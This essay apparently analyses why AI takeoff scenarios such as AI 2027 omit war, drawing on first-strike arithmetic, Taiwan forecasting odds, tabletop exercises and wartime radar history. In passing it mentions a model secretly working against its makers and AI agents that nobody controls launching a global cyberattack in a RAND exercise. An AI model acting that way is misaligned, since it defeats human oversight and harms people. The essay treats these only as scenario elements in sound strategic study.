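A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let L be the cost of coming second to a rival that uses its AI to dominate, and q the chance that the rival would really do so. Let W be the cost of a war, and p the chance that an attack would prevent the domination. Waiting then costs qL on average, and attacking costs W + (1 − p)qL. Attacking is the better choice only if

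pqL > W

In AI 2027, L is very large for China's leaders, since they could lose their country's independence and their own power. q is also high after the president has refused every offer. But p may be small, because OpenBrain has several sites and an attack would not erase its algorithms. If p is 10 percent and q is 80 percent, attacking makes sense only if coming second is at least 12.5 times as bad as the war. If the war would be as bad as coming second, as a nuclear war might well be, attacking never makes sense.

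China's restraint is therefore easier to defend than Alexander's argument suggests, if any attack would probably lead to nuclear war. This defense is weaker for limited violence, such as sabotaging a power line or bribing an insider to damage equipment, which costs far less than a missile strike and is easier to deny. Yet China never tries to damage OpenBrain's data centers before the story splits, although its spies have been inside the company for years. In the slowdown ending, both sides do try to sabotage each other, with partial success. China's long period of stealing from OpenBrain without sabotaging it is harder to believe than the absence of an all-out war.

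The calculation also assumes that leaders can estimate these chances and act on them calmly. A government that overestimated its chance of success, or expected a limited war when its enemy did not, could attack when it should have waited.

### Should China have blockaded Taiwan at once?

Some readers thought the story gave China a good reason to move against Taiwan much earlier. In the discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a commenter asked the team to revise its compute forecast, because China could roughly match the United States in compute by cutting off the American supply from Taiwan. Neither side would then have a large enough lead to take the time to fix a dangerous AI. The commenter also asked the team to publish the rules of its tabletop exercise, which would let outsiders test such moves.

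The scenario's numbers support part of this objection. Smuggled and imported chips make up a little under half of the computing power that China adds in the year to mid-2026, so a blockade would hurt China less than the United States, which depends on TSMC for most of its chips. OpenBrain needs three times as much electricity at the end of 2026 as it did a year earlier, so a blockade in mid-2026 would interrupt its fastest growth. By August 2027, when the hawks press hardest, superintelligence is four months away and OpenBrain already has most of the chips it will use. The hawks' advice was better a year earlier, when it appears in the scenario only as two short questions.

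A blockade in 2026 could slow OpenBrain down, but it would not give DeepCent as much compute as the whole American industry before the story ends. China has 10 percent of the world's compute and American companies have 70 percent, so China would need nearly three years to catch up, even if its stock doubled every year and the American stock stopped growing.

The story also suggests why China's leader might hesitate in 2026. He has long distrusted software companies and has only just accepted that AI matters. With a blockade, he would risk war with the United States over a technology he had been trying to avoid. By the time he fully understands AI's importance, a blockade has lost much of its value. This is a believable way for a government to miss its chance, and the story could have made it explicit in a sentence.

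*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* starts from the same shortage of chips and has China invade in late 2026. That ending is no better supported than the peaceful one, but it shows that a small change to the plot can produce a war.

Another criticism is that AI 2027 pays little attention to the invasion of Taiwan that the Chinese "were prepping" regardless of AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes real preparations, including special landing barges, exercises with civilian ferries, and drills around the island that could quickly turn into a blockade. Some people expect trouble in 2027, the hundredth anniversary of China's army. AI 2027 is set mostly in that year, but it mentions the preparations in half a sentence and only as a complication in the contest over AI.

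### AI 2040 and the ten-year deal

The ten-year delay in AI 2040: Plan A is meant to avoid war, among other dangers. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The plan calls for an agreement among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep building stronger AI, but slowly.

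The peace depends on the two countries becoming extremely transparent about their AI research, which Lawfare describes as a way to keep either from feeling forced to race. A government that can see its rival's work has less reason to fear a sudden defeat, and so less reason to strike first. In the calculation above, transparency lowers q.

Letting companies continue also makes cheating less rewarding. AI 2027 had already considered the problem of cheating. If both countries switched off all their AI chips, a hidden data center with 5 percent of the old compute could still do research at about 5 percent of the old speed, and over the years the country that was better at cheating would pull ahead. If large, monitored data centers keep running, a small hidden one can't compete with them. The drawback is that if the agreement collapsed, both governments could use the large data centers to start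 racing again with far more computing power than they had in 2030.

In AI 2027, the same two governments fail to reach such an agreement, mainly because of an obstacle that is "not technical but political". AI 2040 assumes that they overcome this obstacle, and its supporters are open about that assumption. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's post on the new scenario, calls it "a wish list". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, write that he also discussed the most likely alternatives, "both good and disastrous".

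The team tests policies by working out in detail how they would operate, a method Lawfare calls "scenario scrutiny", and a wish list can be tested the same way. A policy that has to last ten years should be able to survive the sort of crisis that is likely in that time. If the annual risk of a war from causes other than AI is 3 percent, as imagined earlier, the chance of one starting is just under 2 percent in the seven months in AI 2027 between China's thoughts of war and the treaty, and about 26 percent over the plan's decade. Slowing AI down may make a war over AI much less likely, but it leaves more time for other wars to interrupt the agreement.

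An outside war could do that without damaging any data centers. Two countries on opposite sides of a war over Taiwan would be unlikely to keep admitting each other's inspectors, so each would have to guess what the other was doing with its chips. The fear that the agreement was meant to remove would return during the war.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object to the plan for a different reason. According to Semafor, they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his team were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy the benefits of AI only by avoiding its risks. This disagreement also affects the risk of war, because a government that shared the accelerationists' view would see little reason to sign an agreement but could still fear coming second. Alexander's argument for striking first would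 then apply in full.

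## Why authors leave war out, and whether the reasons hold

Short timelines are the best reason for leaving war out of a takeoff scenario. If AI will outdo human researchers within a year, a war over something other than AI has little time to start. This reason is weaker for longer timelines, and it does not apply to wars that AI provokes.

Some authors have explained their choices. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation of events, and AI 2040 recommends a peaceful path but doesn't predict one. Most other explanations are readers' guesses: that forecasting models only extend past trends, that AI specialists know too little about international relations, that they trust deterrence, that a war would make the story too hard to continue, or that they don't want to encourage hawks. Some of these guesses fit the published scenarios poorly.

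### The case for counting outside shocks

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes forecasters for leaving out outside shocks without saying so or estimating them, even though a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips. The post does not say that war is likely, and its author claims no expertise on China. It also calls for forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive if a war had already started. The earlier discussions it cites on that question were more than two years old.

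When the post appeared, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, gave an invasion of Taiwan about a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought the 2027 figure was perhaps a bit high.

Kokotajlo objected instead to the post's claim that the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expected takeoff in the 2030s. He called this a misleading conclusion to draw from his team's new model and linked to a graph of his own and Lifland's timelines. The author apologised and explained that they had mistaken the model's results under Lifland's median settings for the team's view. Those settings gave 2031 for an automated coder and 2034 for superintelligence. The corrected post says that some of the forecasters have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s.

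The correction only slightly weakens the argument. Another commenter pointed out that both forecasters at the time gave automated coders at most a 27 percent chance of arriving by January 2028, and less than 40 percent by January 2029. On those forecasts, any war over Taiwan in 2027 or 2028 would probably have come first. The argument is weaker now because both men have since moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo replied only about the dates and did not address whether a forecast meant to consider everything should mention war.

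### How the risk adds up

Suppose that a war has a chance h of starting in any given year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance that at least one war starts within n years is then

1 − (1 − h)^n

Here 1 − h is the chance of peace in a single year. Raising it to the power n gives the chance of peace in all n years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of war. At 5 percent a year, the risk is about 10 percent over two years, 23 percent over five and 40 percent over ten. It passes 50 percent in the fourteenth year.

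In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. If the chance of war is 5 percent a year, the chance of one starting was about 7 percent before the first date and 16 percent before the second. But Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, and at the same annual rate the risk of war by then is 90 percent. A forecaster who gives some weight to much later dates therefore can't judge the risk of war from the median alone.

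Nobody knows the right value of h, and it depends on which wars count. Taiwan is the case people bet on most. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) collects estimates on Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores people for accuracy. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* will use Metaculus's ruling on whether an invasion has happened. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks a price from Polymarket, where people bet real money. Metaculus has separate questions about a blockade and about control of the island.

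| What the question counts | Deadline | Chance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2028 | 20% | Metaculus, mid-2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2030 | 30% | Metaculus, mid-2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2035 | 41% | Metaculus, mid-2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2030 | 32% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | Orrery, July 2026 |
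| Full-scale blockade | Start of 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Start of 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Start of 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

The forecasters thought a blockade was more likely than an invasion, and an invasion more likely than a Chinese victory. The blockade figures are the most relevant to the supply of AI chips, because a blockade could stop deliveries without an invasion. Most discussions of AI timelines instead quote the lower odds of an invasion.

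The simple formula assumes a constant yearly rate, h, which fits the blockade forecasts well but the 2025 invasion forecasts less well. The blockade odds imply about 12 percent a year before 2030 and about 13 percent afterwards. The invasion odds imply an average of a little over 5 percent a year up to 2035, but nearly 8 percent a year until 2030 and about 3 percent after that. Forecasters apparently saw the late 2020s as the more dangerous period, which is also when many AI researchers expect a takeoff. The two prices from 2026 imply 9 or 10 percent a year. At that rate, an 18-month takeoff starting now would face roughly a 14 percent risk of an invasion of Taiwan. These figures are rough because different people answered the questions on different dates, and little money is traded in the Polymarket contract.

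Some specialists were less worried. In March, ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, judged an attack unlikely because purges had left two men to run China's top military body alongside their other jobs. It also considered the opposite reading, that China's leader, Xi Jinping, may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred to be ready by 2035 instead of 2027. An assessment quoted by Improve the News (2026) in April found that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. This is more reassuring about a planned invasion in 2027 than about a blockade or a crisis that escalates out of control.

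The assumption that the years are independent is also doubtful. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan joining the wars over Ukraine and Iran, and argues that a long war with Iran would give China an opportunity. The United States had already moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. If one war makes the next more likely, a forecaster should raise h when a large war begins.

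The argument from short timelines holds for someone who expects automated research within a year or so, though even then the risk of a war over Taiwan is closer to one in ten than to zero. For someone who expects automated research in the mid-2030s, such a war is too likely to leave out without comment.

### The likeliest next step

If an author writes one chapter for each of the next ten years and thinks war has a 10 percent chance of starting in any of them, peace is the likelier outcome in every chapter. But ten years of peace have only a 35 percent chance, so a story that chooses peace every time will probably turn out false, even though each choice was reasonable.

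The peaceful version is still the most likely single storyline, at 35 percent, because the other 65 percent is divided among wars that start in ten different years. A war in the first year has only a 10 percent chance. A reader who wants the most probable sequence of events should therefore get the peaceful one, but it is a mistake to infer that peace is more likely than war.

This explains the absence of outside wars better than any theory about the authors' beliefs. It also predicts that scenarios will leave out pandemics, depressions and assassinations, which have similar odds in any given year. Romeo's 2032 story avoids the problem by splitting into two branches, only one of which includes a war.

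The method of writing the most likely next step is harder to defend when the story's own events make war more likely. A war unrelated to the story may never be more likely than not in any given month, but a country about to lose everything might well attack. In the winter before superintelligence arrives in AI 2027, the author has to work out whether an attack is the most likely next step, and can't rule it out just because most months are uneventful.

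### Guesses about the authors

The complaint that models only extend past trends is fair. Gan's figure for the growth of training compute goes back to the early 2010s, and nobody has cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan since then. Longer trends in computing span large wars, but a trend can't show how an unprecedented shock would affect what it measures.

Forecasters can correct for this by hand. Let w be the chance of a war before some date, and let P(peace) and P(war) be the chances that the AI arrives by that date without a war and with one. The overall forecast is

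P = (1 − w) × P(peace) + w × P(war)

Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 in peacetime and a 25 percent chance if there is a war, and the chance of war is 30 percent. The overall chance is then 42.5 percent, only 7.5 points below the peacetime figure. Forecasters disagree with each other by much more than that, which may be why few of them adjust for war. But a government preparing for 2030 would want to see the peacetime and wartime figures separately, because the two situations are very different.

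AI specialists' lack of training in war may make the wars they write about less convincing, but it doesn't prevent them from including war in their scenarios. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is entirely about war, and its author is an amateur on China. Hiring experts wouldn't settle the odds of war either, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that most specialists in politics forecast political events poorly.

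It is reasonable to expect deterrence to hold for another year, since even the more pessimistic odds on an invasion imply a 90 percent chance that it will. But the military balance may change. A reader of the Taiwan post suggested that Taiwan could threaten mainland targets with cruise missiles, or revive the secret nuclear programme that it gave up under American pressure. Another replied that a new attempt to get nuclear weapons would make war highly probable. AI could upset the balance in a similar way, by threatening to make a rival's weapons useless. An author who relies on deterrence throughout a takeoff needs to explain why it would survive that change, and AI 2027 mostly leaves this unexplained.

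It is certainly hard to continue a scenario after a war starts. CFG's "Hot War" stops soon after the first strikes on data centers, and the "Optimistic" timeline ends while the new factories are still under construction. The Taiwan post shows why. Its author expects everyone to lose Taiwan's chips but can't say whether the United States or China would come out ahead, since both depend on them. A peace deal might even give China better access to chips than it had before the war, if American leaders didn't yet understand why that access mattered.

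Still, one commenter on the post worked out how AI 2027 might continue after an invasion. Both governments merge their AI companies early, before anyone discovers that the leading American model is working against its makers. By then, the Americans have no more companies to take over and perhaps too small a lead, so they can't risk slowing down. Negotiating with China is also much harder after the invasion, so the war removes the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings. The commenter did this in a few paragraphs, so the difficulty of continuing the story is a weak reason for a team that spent months on its scenario to leave war out.

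The last guess, that authors fear giving hawks ideas, does not fit AI 2027 well. A detailed story in which an attack succeeds could be used to argue for one, but AI 2027 describes the Pentagon's plans for missile strikes and the case that Chinese hawks make for moving against Taiwan. Writers worried about encouraging hawks would have cut those passages first. Alexander has also explained in public why a losing country might strike first. The guess is more plausible for AI 2040, which recommends that governments sign a deal and would gain nothing by showing that deal collapse into war. But that is enough to explain why it leaves war out, even if its authors had no fear of encouraging hawks.

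### A forecast that gives war a number

At least one forecast has done what the Taiwan post calls for. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Sanders and Allyn-Feuer listed ten conditions that would all have to be met before AI could do nearly any human task at an affordable price. Five concerned technology and production, such as better algorithms and a huge increase in chip supply. The other five were the absence of disruptions, including war, heavy regulation, pandemics and depressions. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent, and the chance that war would derail AI at 30 percent.

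They then multiplied the ten probabilities together. The five technical steps came to about 1 percent:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.011

The five disruptions left a 38 percent chance of staying on course, with war as one of the two factors of 0.7:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

The product is 0.4 percent, and removing war would raise it only to about 0.6 percent. The result is low almost entirely because of the technical steps. People who reject the estimates for those steps, as Kokotajlo and Lifland clearly would, can still use the estimate for war.

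Critics objected to multiplying the probabilities. Splitting an event into many steps and giving each a modest probability tends to produce a tiny product, especially if the steps overlap or the event could happen in other ways. Each probability should also assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The estimate for war was vulnerable on this point because much of it rested on Taiwan. One of the earlier steps was an enormous expansion of chip production, and Taiwan would probably matter much less in a world that had built all those factories. The forecasters accepted this and said they might have relied too heavily on where chips are made today.

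A second objection was about timing. If the technical steps had only a 1 percent chance of being complete by 2043, then in most cases where they succeeded, they would do so just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a war to interfere afterwards. The forecasters answered that they meant wars that happen before advanced AI, in worlds that would otherwise have developed it. This makes the calculation coherent, but the 30 percent then covers possible wars over two decades and doesn't estimate the risk during the few months of a takeoff.

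The most damaging objection was that the list contained only bad surprises. The same critic proposed three good ones: an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, a scientific breakthrough by an early and expensive AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting AI back on course by 2043 raises the estimate from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent, and even a 1 percent chance each raises it to about 3 percent. One of the forecasters called it "very reasonable" to include such possibilities.

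War belongs on both lists because it could cut off chips, but it could also persuade a government to spend without limit. Multiplying by 0.7 accounts only for the first effect, and leaves no chance of success by the deadline if a war derails AI. The formula with P(peace) and P(war) accounts for both effects, because P(war) can be anywhere from zero to above P(peace). Few people expect it to be higher. Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18 percent, although only a handful of people had traded on it. A commenter on the 2023 forecast guessed 20 percent for a similar question, and more if the war started by about 2030, which would leave more time for military spending to speed up AI.

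### What happens when players decide

Tabletop exercises can test whether the format of a written story keeps war out. Players choose their own moves, and a facilitator or dice decide the results, so an event with a one-in-three chance happens in about a third of the games instead of never.

The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, in which a team divides up its research effort and takes up to two other actions, openly or in secret. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among others. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement,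 which takes a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to.

War was common in the games. In around a third of the most recent ones, China invaded Taiwan to take over TSMC's factories, mainly because of the competition for compute. In "quite a few", the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, sometimes by hacking and sometimes by force. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Losing Taiwan set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. The games left the three facilitators much more worried about a war caused by fear of a rival's AI. Their fields are the philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, and none of them has a doctorate in international relations, which is further evidence that AI specialists don't overlook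 war simply for lack of training.

The AI Futures Project's games, which sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan, are even more useful for judging AI 2027 because the same people produced both. In one game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the remaining chips.

The games and the written story are easy to reconcile. If China invades Taiwan in a third of games, an author who always follows the most likely course will still write a story without an invasion. The AI 2027 team could have believed in a large risk of war the whole time, though readers of the story alone couldn't have known that.

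The frequencies are probably too high. Governments in Intelligence Rising can win by building up military power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, which gives a losing team little reason to accept defeat. They made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to keep world politics familiar throughout the game, and this squeezes several crises into a short time. Players who attack on the last turn don't face the consequences. The facilitators designed the game, judge whether attacks succeed and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they may steer the story.

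Another weakness is that the players came mostly from Europe and the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found many of them more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain and none were in China, so an invasion of Taiwan in these games is usually a Western guess about what Chinese leaders would do. Facilitators also filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so claims like "quite a few" depend partly on memory.

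RAND's "Day After AGI" series avoids some of these problems by giving players less freedom. Participants act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and the exercise ends with their recommendation. Predd and colleagues ran the "Two Moonshots" scenario six times. In it, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider moves that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead.

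*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another exercise in the series, in which AI agents that nobody controls launch a worldwide cyberattack. Players who suspected China wanted measures that were incompatible with those wanted by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. A government could therefore start a war over an attack that no other state had made. The ten games can't show how often that would happen, because no team plays China and nobody acts on the players' advice.

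The wars in all these exercises result from the contest over AI or from something an AI has done. Like the written scenarios, the games almost entirely leave out wars that start for other reasons, although those would be easy to add. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, so a facilitator could represent a war with a 5 percent yearly chance by rolling a ten-sided die each turn and starting the war on a one.

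## Radar: a technology that war accelerated

None of the fourteen scenarios has a war that speeds up AI as a whole, but the Second World War sped up the development of radar. Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States already had working sets when the fighting began in September 1939. The war led to radar that used much shorter wavelengths, and to the manufacture of radar in enormous numbers.

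### How radar works

A radar set sends out a very short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and waits for an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from an object at a distance of

R = ct/2

The division by two accounts for the pulse's journey out and back. An aircraft 1,000 yards away returns an echo in about six millionths of a second. The antenna sends the pulses out in a beam, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target. *Radar*, an August 1945 report by the US government's Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, explains that for an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength. Shortening the wavelength from 1.5 metres to 10 centimetres makes the beam 15 times narrower, so the set can separate targets that would otherwise blur together. This mattered most in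 aircraft, which can't carry large antennas. Engineers call waves of a few centimetres microwaves.

### What existed before the war

Britain developed radar because it feared bombers. In 1934 the Air Ministry's researchers concluded that they had no adequate way to detect an air attack in time, and a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for one in January 1935. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a radio laboratory, had been investigating a death ray, but it would have needed far too much power. He therefore asked his staff for other ideas, and they remembered that aircraft reflected radio waves. By September 1939, Britain had 18 warning stations from the English Channel to the Scottish border and had placed radar contracts totalling £10 million. The Royal Air Force had also spent two years working with scientists on how to turn radar reports into orders for fighter pilots.

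The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and atomic weapons, rates German radar sets the most versatile and robust of the period. In April 1936 the German navy decided to put radar on all its cruisers and battleships, but it hid its air-warning radar from the air force until 1938. Germany also had nothing like Britain's system for acting quickly on what the sets detected.

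The United States was slower. Two navy scientists, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, noticed in 1922 that a passing steamer disturbed their radio signals, but their laboratory did not demonstrate a pulsed radar until 1934. In 1935 Congress provided the first money specifically for radar, $100,000. The navy signed its first contract with a manufacturer, for six sets, in October 1939.

Japan had done some advanced work without following it up. Yagi Hidetsugu, an engineering professor, invented an antenna in 1926 that the British and Americans later used in their radars. At a naval review in 1939, an experimental radar working at a wavelength of 10 centimetres detected ships up to 5 kilometres away.

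Early warning of air raids, the first radar on warships and the first experimental airborne sets all came before the war, so the war did not produce them. But in September 1939 nobody could generate enough power for a good microwave radar, and no country was making radar sets by the thousand.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

Existing transmitters produced only about a hundredth of the power that radar needed at much shorter wavelengths. The Admiralty sponsored a group at the University of Birmingham to find something better, and by late February 1940 two of its physicists, John Randall and Harry Boot, had built the cavity magnetron, a metal block with several hollow chambers. A magnetic field bends a stream of electrons past the chambers' openings, and microwaves build up inside, much as air blown past the opening of a whistle produces a note. Engineers at the General Electric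 Company in Britain raised the magnetron's power to more than 100 kilowatts by 1941 and almost a megawatt by 1943.

Britain had too much other war production to exploit the magnetron fully. In July 1940 it proposed exchanging secrets with the United States, and in September a delegation led by Tizard took a magnetron across the Atlantic. President Roosevelt had approved a National Defense Research Committee in June, and according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its microwave group had already searched for a sufficiently powerful source and found none. Within a month of the visit, the group decided to set up a central laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its misleading name, the Radiation Laboratory, suggested nuclear physics, which people thought too immature to affect the war.

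The laboratory opened in November 1940 and detected its first echoes in January. It tested a set in an aircraft in March 1941 and had another working on a destroyer by mid-May. On June 30, less than eight months after the opening, the navy ordered a production version of the destroyer set.

The laboratory began with 30 physicists. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) puts its staff at almost 3,900 by late 1945, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a peak of 3,500. By then the laboratory was spending close to $4 million a month, nearly 40 times what Congress granted for radar research in 1935. Estimates of how many systems it developed range from just over 100 to 150. AIP credits it with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war. By July 1945, American forces had received $2.7 billion worth of radar equipment from an industry that had hardly existed in 1940.

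Microwave radar took longer to reach the battlefield than these dates suggest. Manufacturers delivered no microwave equipment for operational use in 1941. Even by January 1943, most of the sets the American army had received came from its own earlier work on longer waves. The army and navy were still fighting largely with pre-war technology more than two years after the laboratory opened. A mobilisation that took as long to produce results would come too late for the 18-month AI takeoff described earlier, although software can reach its users much faster than radar sets did.

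Once microwave sets arrived, they helped turn the war against German submarines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 together, when aircraft with radar destroyed 25 submarines. Codebreaking, powerful searchlights and better search methods also helped.

### Why the work went so fast

The scientists already understood the principle behind radar. Heinrich Hertz had shown in 1886 that solid objects reflect radio waves, and American physicists had used pulses since 1925 to measure the height of a reflecting layer in the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the leaders of American wartime science, thought that research in a crisis had to rely on "the basic knowledge at hand". Gross and Sampat endorse this view in *Crisis Innovation* (2022), a summary of their economic research on the wartime effort.

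The military also knew what it wanted radar to do, and could see quickly whether it worked. When German bombers switched to night raids in 1940, British fighters could hardly find them. In January 1941 the Royal Air Force flew 198 sorties for every bomber it shot down. New ground stations then guided each fighter close to its target, and its crew used an improved onboard radar for the final approach. Within months the figure fell to 47 sorties, without microwave radar. Part of the gain came from new procedures that controllers and crews learned by using the equipment against real raids.

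American researchers and manufacturers learned from the fighting as well. The Radiation Laboratory opened a branch in England, where about 100 people installed new equipment, repaired it and sent reports home. Factories often changed a radar set in the middle of a production run after hearing how it had performed. Funding rarely delayed work. The wartime research agency could review a project within a week, and its contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract.

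Allies made up for each other's shortages. Britain had the magnetron and experience of using radar in combat, and the United States had factories and physicists that German bombers couldn't reach. The British government ordered 4,000 sets of a radar for hunting submarines in the spring of 1940, but the bombing delayed production.

Some of this would help AI less than it helped radar. Radar research had been so small that a government could multiply its budget many times over, whereas the compute used to train AI was already growing fast without a war. The Allies could also expand radar production in a country far from the fighting. A war over Taiwan would threaten the chip factories, and governments could not replace them quickly, however urgent the need.

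### Germany and Japan fall behind

German researchers had been the first to explore microwaves systematically. In January 1939, however, officials told them to concentrate on longer wavelengths, because Germany was short of skilled staff and had no sufficiently powerful microwave source. The war, which began eight months later, did not cause this halt but helped to prolong it. In early 1941 the commander of Germany's night fighters asked for an airborne radar. Wilhelm Runge, of the electronics company Telefunken, proposed one that worked at 20 centimetres. He was told that there was no time for experiments and that the company should use its experience with 50-centimetre waves.

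Urgency therefore led the Americans to put their best physicists to work on microwaves, while it led the Germans to stay with the technology they knew. But the Americans had just received a magnetron. The Germans had none, so Runge's superiors had some reason to prefer a less ambitious set that night fighters could use soon. The first aircraft to carry it were flying by February 1942.

The Germans got their magnetron by shooting down a British bomber near Rotterdam on February 2, 1943. The bomber carried H2S, a microwave radar that showed the crew the ground below, which the British were using on only its second mission. German engineers reported on the wreckage within weeks and had a copy ready for testing within six months. Some 3,000 scientific staff began studying crashed bombers, and by the end of the year German fighters could find British bombers by following their H2S signals. According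 to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Germany had largely closed the technical gap by late 1944, but it no longer had enough aircraft to carry advanced sets. Telefunken's magnetron radar for night fighters entered service in April 1945, and only about 25 were used. Like China's theft of a model in AI 2027, the capture gave Germany knowledge but not the industry needed to use it.

Both sides also held back a simple way to defeat radar, for fear that the enemy would copy it. By late 1941 British scientists had developed Window, strips of aluminium foil that fill a radar screen with false echoes. Commanders did not use it until July 1943, because they feared the Germans would drop foil over Britain. The Germans already had their own foil strips, and their leaders had forbidden research on them for the same reason.

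In Japan, the war first increased interest in radar and later destroyed the means of producing it. The navy had worried that radar signals would reveal the position of its ships. It changed its mind after British ships with radar surprised an Italian squadron at night in March 1941, and that August it ordered a crash programme. But none of the Japanese ships at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 had radar. When the war ended, Japanese sets were about as good as British ones had been in 1940.

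The Office of the Secretary of Defense considers rivalry between the Japanese army and navy the most important obstacle to Japan's radar development during the war. Each had its own research programme, and manufacturers had to keep the two separate. The services did not let civilian scientists board warships to see their equipment in use, so Japan had little of the feedback that helped the Allies. By one estimate, it also had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States thought necessary for a full radar programme. By the end of 1944, bombing had destroyed or displaced about 80 percent of Japan's capacity to make microwave equipment. Germany gave little help because it expected any secrets it shared with Japan to end up in Allied hands.

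### What radar left to later industries

The Joint Board expected radar itself to have only a mild effect on civilian life, mainly by making travel by sea and air safer. It expected the components to have a much larger effect. Thousands of engineers had spent the war improving parts that radios and televisions also used, and the electronics industry had become as large as the pre-war car industry. The Radiation Laboratory published much of its knowledge in 28 technical volumes between 1947 and 1951.

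Later economic research supports the Joint Board's view. Gross and Sampat, describing a study carried out with Maria Roche of Harvard Business School, conclude that the radar programme left the radar and electronics industries with technical knowledge, trained people, factories and a dependable customer in the military. Their findings can't establish how large the electronics industry would have become without the war.

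Wartime secrecy, however, held back some development. At the height of the secrecy, the American patent office was hiding more than half of new patents in sensitive fields such as radar and atomic energy, and as many as 90 percent in some of them. Gross found that companies outside the war effort responded by patenting less in these fields, and that secrecy made it harder for others to build on the hidden inventions. The government lifted most of the secrecy orders when the war ended. If AI were still kept secret after a war, civilian developers might have much less to build on.

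### Would radar have come as fast in peace?

The argument that radar would have arrived without the war rests on how many people had the idea. Engineers in several countries developed pulsed radar independently in the 1930s, and Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* notes that the United States had several working models before Britain shared its secrets. The argument is clearly right for basic warning radar, which arrived in peacetime.

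The argument that radar would have arrived about as soon without the war is much weaker for microwave radar. German and American researchers had both tried microwaves in the 1930s but lacked a powerful enough source. Someone would probably have invented the cavity magnetron eventually, because Telefunken and others were interested in using short waves to send messages. But message links need far less power than radar, so civilian work gave companies little reason to develop a more powerful source. Commercial demand for radar itself was weak too. In 1904, the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer showed shipping lines a radio device for preventing collisions, and they were impressed but did not buy it. Without the war, good microwave sets would probably have come years later, and nobody would have needed thousands of them at once.

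Much of radar's early acceleration came from the fear of war in the 1930s, before any fighting. Britain funded its warning stations because it expected German bombers, while the Americans, who felt safer, left radar to about half a dozen scientists working part-time. Takeoff scenarios contain plenty of that fear, as when China merges its AI companies in AI 2027, so they may already include part of the boost that a war would give.

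## Rocketry: a technology that war redirected

Governments developed radar for their armed forces, and the war gave them more of it, but rocketry began with amateurs who hoped to travel into space. The German army took over the field in 1932 to make weapons, and in 1942 it flew the first large liquid-fuel rocket. The takeover came seven years before the war, so preparing for war was enough to change the purpose of rockets.

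### Rockets for travelling into space

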